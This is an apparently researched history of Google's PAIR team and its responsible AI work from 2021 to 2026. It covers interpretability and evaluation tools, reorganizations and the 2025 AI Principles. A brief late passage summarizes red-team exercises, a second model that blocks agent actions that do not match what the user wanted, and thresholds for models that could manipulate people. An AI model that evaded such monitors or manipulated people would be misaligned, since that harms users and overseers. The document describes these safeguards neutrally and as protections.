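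The developer connects a model and a dataset to LIT and examines both in a web browser. One panel lists the examples in a searchable table. Another draws each example as a point and places it near others that the model represents in a similar way. The developer can select an example, edit it and run the model again, as in the What-If Tool. LIT can also use information from inside the model, if the developer provides it, to estimate how much each word influenced the result. A common estimate is

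$$s_i=e_i\cdot\nabla_{e_i}f$$

Here $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents word $i$ inside the model, and $f$ is the model's score for a class, such as "toxic". The gradient, $\nabla_{e_i}f$, shows how the score responds to small changes in those numbers. A large positive $s_i$ suggests that the word pushed the score up. The estimate can be misleading because replacing a word changes the numbers by much more than the small changes the gradient describes.

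Croak (2023), in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*, describes a typical fault that a developer could investigate this way. A classifier for toxic comments may give different results for "I am a man" and "I am a lesbian". In a hypothetical debugging session, the first sentence scores 0.05 for toxicity and the second 0.70. LIT's word scores point to "lesbian" as the cause. When the developer substitutes the word into other harmless sentences, the score jumps each time, so the problem is not limited to one sentence. A search of the training data then shows that most of the comments containing the word are insults, so the model has learned to treat the word as a sign of abuse.

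The developer can now add harmless comments that contain the word, retrain the model and compare the two versions in LIT. Google also released Counterfactual Logit Pairing, a library that trains a model to give similar results when only a sensitive word changes. The developer can use LIT to find the fault and check the repair, but someone still has to decide whether a score of, say, 0.15 is good enough for release.

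Croak wrote that LIT "has been widely used in Google" for debugging, reviewing model releases, finding fairness problems and cleaning up datasets. This was a stronger claim about internal use than Google had made for any PAIR tool in its 2019 and 2020 reports. But Croak didn't name any teams, say how many people used LIT, or describe a release that changed because of it.

### Know Your Data and data cards

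Know Your Data addresses problems that arise before training. It lets users explore a large dataset and see which attributes tend to occur together. Google's example in the 2021 report compares words about age with words about movement in image captions.

A hypothetical collection of 10,000 captions shows how such a comparison works. Suppose 1,000 captions mention an older person and 2,000 mention a movement such as running. If the two were unrelated, the expected number of captions with both would be

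$$\frac{1{,}000\times 2{,}000}{10{,}000}=200$$

If only 80 captions mention both old age and movement, a model that learns from them may associate older people with sitting still. The number may be low because the collection has few pictures of older people moving, or because the caption writers left out the movement or the age. A user has to look at the pictures to find out which, and the remedy differs in each case.

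One team at Google used Know Your Data to look for gender bias in COCO Captions, a collection of more than 300,000 captioned images that developers use to train image models. Another team used the What-If Tool to examine a model of the spread of COVID-19. Google reported both as examples of its researchers using existing tools. The earlier reports rarely named uses of PAIR software inside Google. Both were research projects, and Google did not connect either to a product decision.

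Data cards record how a team made its dataset and which uses suit it. Google launched the Data Cards Playbook in 2021 with a workshop at an academic conference on fairness, and PAIR later released it as free, open material. The Playbook exists because teams often struggle to agree on what to disclose. Its four modules (Ask, Inspect, Answer and Audit) include 33 group activities and 19 patterns for writing good cards. Dixon and Terry say it draws on the experience of more than 20 teams at Google.

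PAIR made the Playbook with Technology, AI, Society and Culture (TASC), another team in RAI-HCT. Wilcox, who led TASC, says that TASC "graduated" in late 2022, when her role as a co-lead of PAIR's group ended. This suggests that TASC grew out of PAIR, and that much of the collaboration was among people who had recently been in the same group.

Data cards were also more directly connected to Google's formal process than LIT or Know Your Data, because reviewers could recommend one, as they did for Google Translate's dataset on gender bias. Meier-Hellstern (2023) presents that recommendation in *Responsible AI for Generative Models* as an application of the principle that AI should be accountable to people. Croak reported that Google also wrote model cards and data cards for large models such as the text generator PaLM and the image generator Imagen.

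By 2023 PAIR was putting more of its effort into generative AI. One project, "agile classifiers", adapted large language models to detect harmful text using as few as 80 examples, so that a small organization could build a filter for a new kind of harassment in about a day. PAIR also contributed to MakerSuite, a Google tool for building prototypes with language models by writing instructions in ordinary language. MakerSuite grew out of PAIR's earlier research on PromptMaker and is one of the clearest cases of PAIR's work becoming a Google product. Dixon and Terry say the tool cut prototyping time from months to minutes.

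### What the merger changed

Doshi told Tech Brew that having a single leadership had given the teams a clearer mission, more contact with one another and more closely aligned goals. Her main example was turning earlier work on model cards and data cards into shared infrastructure that could produce the cards more automatically. This would help PAIR's work, because busy teams are more likely to complete a card if software fills in part of it. The work was still in progress, and Doshi gave no figures for how many cards the teams had produced.

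Former staff saw less change. Hanna said the scope of responsible AI at Google had not grown. Baker said product teams had little incentive to change their work for ethical reasons, and saw a push for research to remain just research. Both had left to join the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, so they had reason to judge Google harshly.

Blake Lemoine's account is harder to discount because he was a senior engineer in the organization, still employed by Google though on paid leave by the time the article appeared, and thought the company was "heading in the right direction". He said that Search, Ads and YouTube were "in no way, shape, or form" required to get ethics reviews from his colleagues. The researchers had to persuade a product team that ethics would improve its product, and if they failed, the team carried on without them. Lemoine named YouTube and SafeSearch,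 which filters explicit search results, as exceptions that asked for help because they heard from users when something went wrong.

Lemoine was talking about the research organization, but product teams could still face an AI Principles review. Croak told Jana that her staff measured how well product teams were adopting recommended practices and fixed any gaps. Her account is compatible with Lemoine's if her staff did this only with teams that had agreed to cooperate.

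Croak reported that her organization's research on language had helped SafeSearch reduce unexpected shocking results by 30%. The improvement came in one of the areas Lemoine had singled out as willing to ask for help. The method involved training models on altered versions of sentences. Croak did not credit a PAIR tool.

Another of Google's promises concerned its review of research papers, which had set off the dispute with Gebru. Google said in the 2021 report that it had updated the process to make it more consistent and transparent. Hanna described the process as arduous and arbitrary, with the outcome depending heavily on who reviewed the paper. When Tech Brew asked in 2022 whether anything had changed, Google declined to say.

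In 2021, Google executives on the Advanced Technology Review Council, the top tier of the AI Principles process, made a binding decision that research on large language models could continue cautiously but that no model should launch without a full review. RAI-HCT could supply evidence and tools for such a review, but the council had the authority to require it.

In February 2023, two years after the merger, Kathy Meier-Hellstern, a director in RAI-HCT, ended a presentation with a list of goals. One unmet goal was for all Google products to use the responsible AI tools by default, as part of the company's technical infrastructure.

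## The move to Google DeepMind and the new AI Principles, 2024 to 2026

Google reorganized its responsible AI work again in early 2024. It split up the Responsible Innovation team, which ran AI Principles reviews, and moved the responsible AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind, the division that builds its Gemini models. A year later it rewrote the AI Principles. PAIR kept publishing through these changes, but it is no longer clear who leads the team.

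### The reorganization of 2024

The Responsible Innovation team changed first. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that its founder, Jen Gennai, left suddenly and 90% of the team moved to trust and safety. The team had reviewed more than 500 projects the year before, including the chatbot Bard. Google said the work would continue but gave few details of how reviews would run. Most product teams had never been required to ask for the reviewers' guidance, according to Digital Watch, so the reviewers' authority depended partly on which projects reached them.

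In April, Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled." Other responsibility teams had recently moved to trust and safety, where Google was spending more on testing. Pichai expected clearer accountability and a faster exchange of lessons between models, products and users. Google was also standardizing its launch requirements for AI features.

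The transfer was part of a larger move to concentrate all of Google's model-building in Google DeepMind. Google had formed that lab in 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, where PAIR began. Google Research kept its work on computing systems, foundational machine learning and algorithms, and applied science and society.

Pichai did not name PAIR or RAI-HCT, the organization that Marian Croak had led since 2021. *End-to-end responsibility* (2024), Google's progress report from that May, confirms the transfer in almost the same words and also names neither. It is unknown whether RAI-HCT survived as a unit, but it can't have kept much of its original purpose without its responsible AI teams.

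Croak stayed at Google. NCWIT's *Marian Rogers Croak*, a profile that mentions a 2026 award, gives Croak's title as Vice President of Human Centered AI and Foundational ML. The title no longer includes "responsible AI". Foundational machine learning is one of the areas Pichai left with Google Research, so Croak probably remained there when the teams moved.

### PAIR's work in the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit

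Two months before the transfer, Google released Gemma, a family of models that developers can download and adapt. Developers who do this need their own safeguards, so Google released the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit at the same time. The toolkit covers how to write a safety policy and build classifiers that detect content the policy forbids.

One of its methods builds a classifier for a specific policy from a small number of examples. The method closely resembles PAIR's agile classifiers and probably came from PAIR's research. Google describes it in its 2025 progress report but does not credit the team.

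PAIR's contribution is easier to establish for LLM Comparator, a tool for comparing the answers of two large language models. Kahng, Tenney and colleagues (2024) designed it for developers who want to know when and why one model does better than another. A developer might use it to check whether a retrained chatbot improves on the old version.

Both models answer the same set of prompts. A third model, the judge, reads each pair of answers, scores them and writes a reason. Scores run from −1.5 to 1.5, with positive numbers favoring A and zero meaning a tie. In an example from the tool's documentation, PAIR's *LLM Comparator*, the prompt asks which city to visit in South Korea. A recommends Seoul and mentions that it is the capital, while B lists Seoul, Busan and Jeju. In one run the judge preferred A for giving more information and scored the pair 1.5. In another it noted that A offered only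 one option and gave −0.5. The overall score is the average:

$$\frac{1.5+(-0.5)}{2}=0.5$$

Judges are often run several times because their answers vary at random, and because the order in which they read the two answers can affect the score. Suppose a judge's real opinion of a pair is $q$, but it adds a bonus $b$ to whichever answer comes first. It gives $q+b$ when A is first and $q-b$ when B is first, and the average is

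$$\frac{(q+b)+(q-b)}{2}=q$$

With $q=0.25$ and $b=0.75$, the two scores are 1.0 and −0.5, which seem to contradict each other but average 0.25. Swapping the order and averaging the scores removes this bias if the bonus is the same both times. It does not remove a preference for long answers, because changing an answer's position doesn't change its length.

A large test produces too many written reasons to read comfortably, so LLM Comparator groups them into themes, such as detail or conciseness, and shows which model did better on each. Developers can also compare results by type of prompt or count features of the answers, such as bulleted lists.

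PAIR demonstrates this with two versions of Gemma. The judge rated version 1.1 above version 1.0 overall and for most types of prompt, mainly because its answers were more detailed. Version 1.1 also used bulleted lists more often and never began an answer with "Sure", which version 1.0 often did. This shows developers what the judge scored highly, but they still have to check whether the extra details are true and users want them.

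According to an abstract on Google Research's profile of Lucas Dixon, the tool's designers worked closely with researchers and engineers at Google, then ran an observational study with people who regularly evaluate their own models. This kind of study can show how experienced people use the tool. Finding out whether it leads to better decisions would require a comparison with people who worked without it.

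On the toolkit's page for *LLM Comparator*, Google recommends the tool for choosing between two models, two prompts or two tunings of one model, and suggests using the judge to assess which model complies better with a policy. But PAIR's documentation includes a disclaimer that the tool is not an official Google product.

PAIR archived the code on 12 February 2026, making it read-only. People can still download and run it. In June 2026, Google's toolkit page still recommended the tool, with no warning that the code had been archived.

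### Is PAIR still an active team?

The best evidence that PAIR moved to Google DeepMind is its staff's affiliations. Dixon, who co-led the team in 2023, was publishing under Google Research in early 2024 and under Google DeepMind by October 2025. Dixon's Google Research profile now lists a director role at Google DeepMind and says Dixon "previously" co-led PAIR. It gives no date for the change and names no successor.

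PAIR itself continued. Bhatia (2026), in *How Google DeepMind is advancing multi-party AI research with Deliberate Lab*, introduces Crystal Qian as a senior research scientist on the team, which the article calls "Google DeepMind PAIR". Bhatia wrote for Prolific, which recruits participants for Qian's studies and had a commercial reason to advertise the connection. That is a reason to discount the article's praise, but it gives little reason to doubt Qian's job title.

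Qian's main project there is Deliberate Lab, free software for experiments in which groups of people and AI models talk and make decisions together. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) explains that most survey platforms handle one person at a time, while existing group platforms require programming. Five of the paper's seven authors list Google DeepMind as their employer, and the code is in PAIR's collection.

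In a typical experiment, participants enter an online lobby, where they read instructions and may have to pass a comprehension check. The experimenter then sorts them into smaller groups, for example to bring together people with opposing views. The groups go through stages such as a chat, a survey and an election. A language model can join as an ordinary participant or as a mediator, with an instruction as simple as "ensure politeness". The software slows the model's messages to the pace of human conversation and lets the experimenter replace people who stop responding, because one dropout can ruin the data for a whole group.

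Over 12 months of public access, 88 experimenters created 597 experiments, and 9,195 participants took part. Psychologists ran online elections, and economists studied negotiations in which an AI intervened. Other users tested AI teachers and debate moderators, or held remote focus groups about products. Qian and colleagues give clearer usage figures than Google had published for PAIR's earlier tools. But experiments averaged only about 15 participants, so many of the 597 were probably small trials or never ran. The figures also do not show whether any Google product changed as a result.

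PAIR's code page listed 45 repositories in August 2026. LLM Comparator was archived, as was Facets, one of the data tools from the 2017 launch, but the What-If Tool and the Learning Interpretability Tool were not. A newer project, Lumi, helps people read research papers with AI, according to Ecosyste.ms' *PAIR code*.

Recent update dates are limited evidence that people are still developing a project. GitHub, which hosts the code, showed updates to the Learning Interpretability Tool and Deliberate Lab in early December 2025, but several less prominent projects were updated on the same day as Deliberate Lab. Some of these updates may have come from a program that automatically proposes newer versions of the software a project relies on.

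There are clearer signs that people maintain Deliberate Lab. In the documentation, *Deliberate Lab*, PAIR offers access to a Google-hosted version, a contact address and office hours. PAIR's main website was also online in June 2026 and still described a multidisciplinary team at Google.

PAIR was therefore almost certainly an active team in February 2026, and most likely still was that summer. Its size is unknown. The leadership above it has changed. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis announced in 2026 that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over Google DeepMind from Hassabis, who became its chair. Jeff Dean, to whom Croak had reported in 2021, was leaving to start a new company. Neither message mentions PAIR or the responsible AI teams.

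### The AI Principles of February 2025

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the seven objectives and four exclusions of 2018 with three tenets:

1. Bold innovation: develop AI that helps people, drives economic progress and enables scientific breakthroughs.
2. Responsible development and deployment: pursue AI responsibly from design and testing through release, and keep learning as its uses change.
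3. Collaborative progress: learn from others and build technology that others can use well.

Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) led with the old exclusions on weapons and surveillance, which have no equivalent in the new AI Principles. Two other exclusions survive in a looser form. Google still promises to assess whether benefits substantially outweigh risks, and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

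Google said it rewrote the principles because AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and because bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had published common frameworks since 2018. It also cited global competition for leadership in AI, arguing that democracies should lead and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that, among other things, "supports national security."

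The first two reasons explain why Google would update the Principles, but not why it would drop a ban on weapons. Only the national security argument is relevant to the ban, and Google did not mention weapons or surveillance in the announcement.

Human rights groups objected within days. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, called the decision a "dangerous precedent" in the group's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025). Human Rights Watch, quoted in Data Center Dynamics, called the shift from refusing weapons work to supporting national security "stark" and was also concerned about armies relying on incomplete or faulty data. A critic in Computer Weekly warned that Google could now sell products for mass surveillance or selecting targets, and called on governments to pass binding rules because companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves.

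The most precise objection concerns the wording on human rights. In 2018 Google said it would not design or deploy technology whose purpose contravened human rights principles. It now promises due diligence to "align with" those principles, along with user goals and social responsibility. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) calls the new reference almost meaningless. That goes a little far, since a company can still fail to carry out due diligence, but outsiders would find this much harder to show than a broken promise not to build something.

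The old exclusions were loose, but they allowed a reviewer to reject a project because it was a weapon. Under the new text, the reviewer has to argue that the project's risks are too great given its benefits, which is harder when the contract is valuable. Google also says it will consider whether a project needs custom research or only widely available technology, but it does not explain how that would affect the decision.

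### Launch reviews in place of lists of tools

Over the same period, Google's progress reports shifted from counts of papers and tools to a focus on how Google tests and approves what it releases.

| Progress report | PAIR's work | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | What-If Tool and People + AI Guidebook among 12 new tools | Research, tools and example projects |
| May 2024 | Guidebook on a timeline of research | A cycle of research, design, governance and sharing |
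| February 2025 | Not named, though Google cites the toolkit that includes LLM Comparator | Launch requirements, red teaming and safeguards |
| February 2026 | Not named, and no PAIR tool appears | Launch reviews, red teaming, AI agents and severe risks from advanced models |

The 2024 report also features Patchscopes, a method that uses a language model to explain in ordinary words what the numbers inside a model represent. Dixon co-authored the Patchscopes paper. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) uses Gemma Scope, a set of tools for looking inside Gemma 2, as its example of interpretability work. The 2025 report also covers the history of model cards but does not mention data cards or the Guidebook.

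Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, takes up much more space in Google's reports than it used to. In the 2025 report, Google said its content red team had completed more than 150 exercises. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) reports more than 350 for 2025 alone. The 2025 report does not state what period its figure covers, so the two figures cannot be used to calculate a growth rate.

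The 2026 report also describes protections for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. In the Chrome browser, a second model can block an agent's action that does not match what the user wanted, and purchases require the user's confirmation. For its most advanced models, Google sets thresholds at which an ability, such as helping with cyberattacks, could cause severe harm. It has added a threshold for models that could systematically manipulate people. Deliberate Lab looks well suited to research on manipulation because it can place people and models in the same conversation, but Google does not mention it.

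PAIR's absence from these reports is not evidence that Google stopped using its tools. The reports' subject had changed, and developers may well use LLM Comparator or the Learning Interpretability Tool before a model reaches formal review. But Google gives no recent example of a launch decision that drew on either tool.

The reports are more specific about who makes launch decisions. In 2025 Google said that executives with responsible AI expertise examined test results and safeguards before deciding on a launch. In 2026 it named a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases. Other forums and central expert reviews cover applications. The AGI Futures Council advises management and the board on the long-term effects of more general AI. Neither report mentions the Responsible Innovation team or the Advanced Technology Review Council, which had been at the top of the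 earlier process.

PAIR now works in the same division as the forum that approves Google's models. Google does not say who sits on the forum or whether PAIR gives it evidence.
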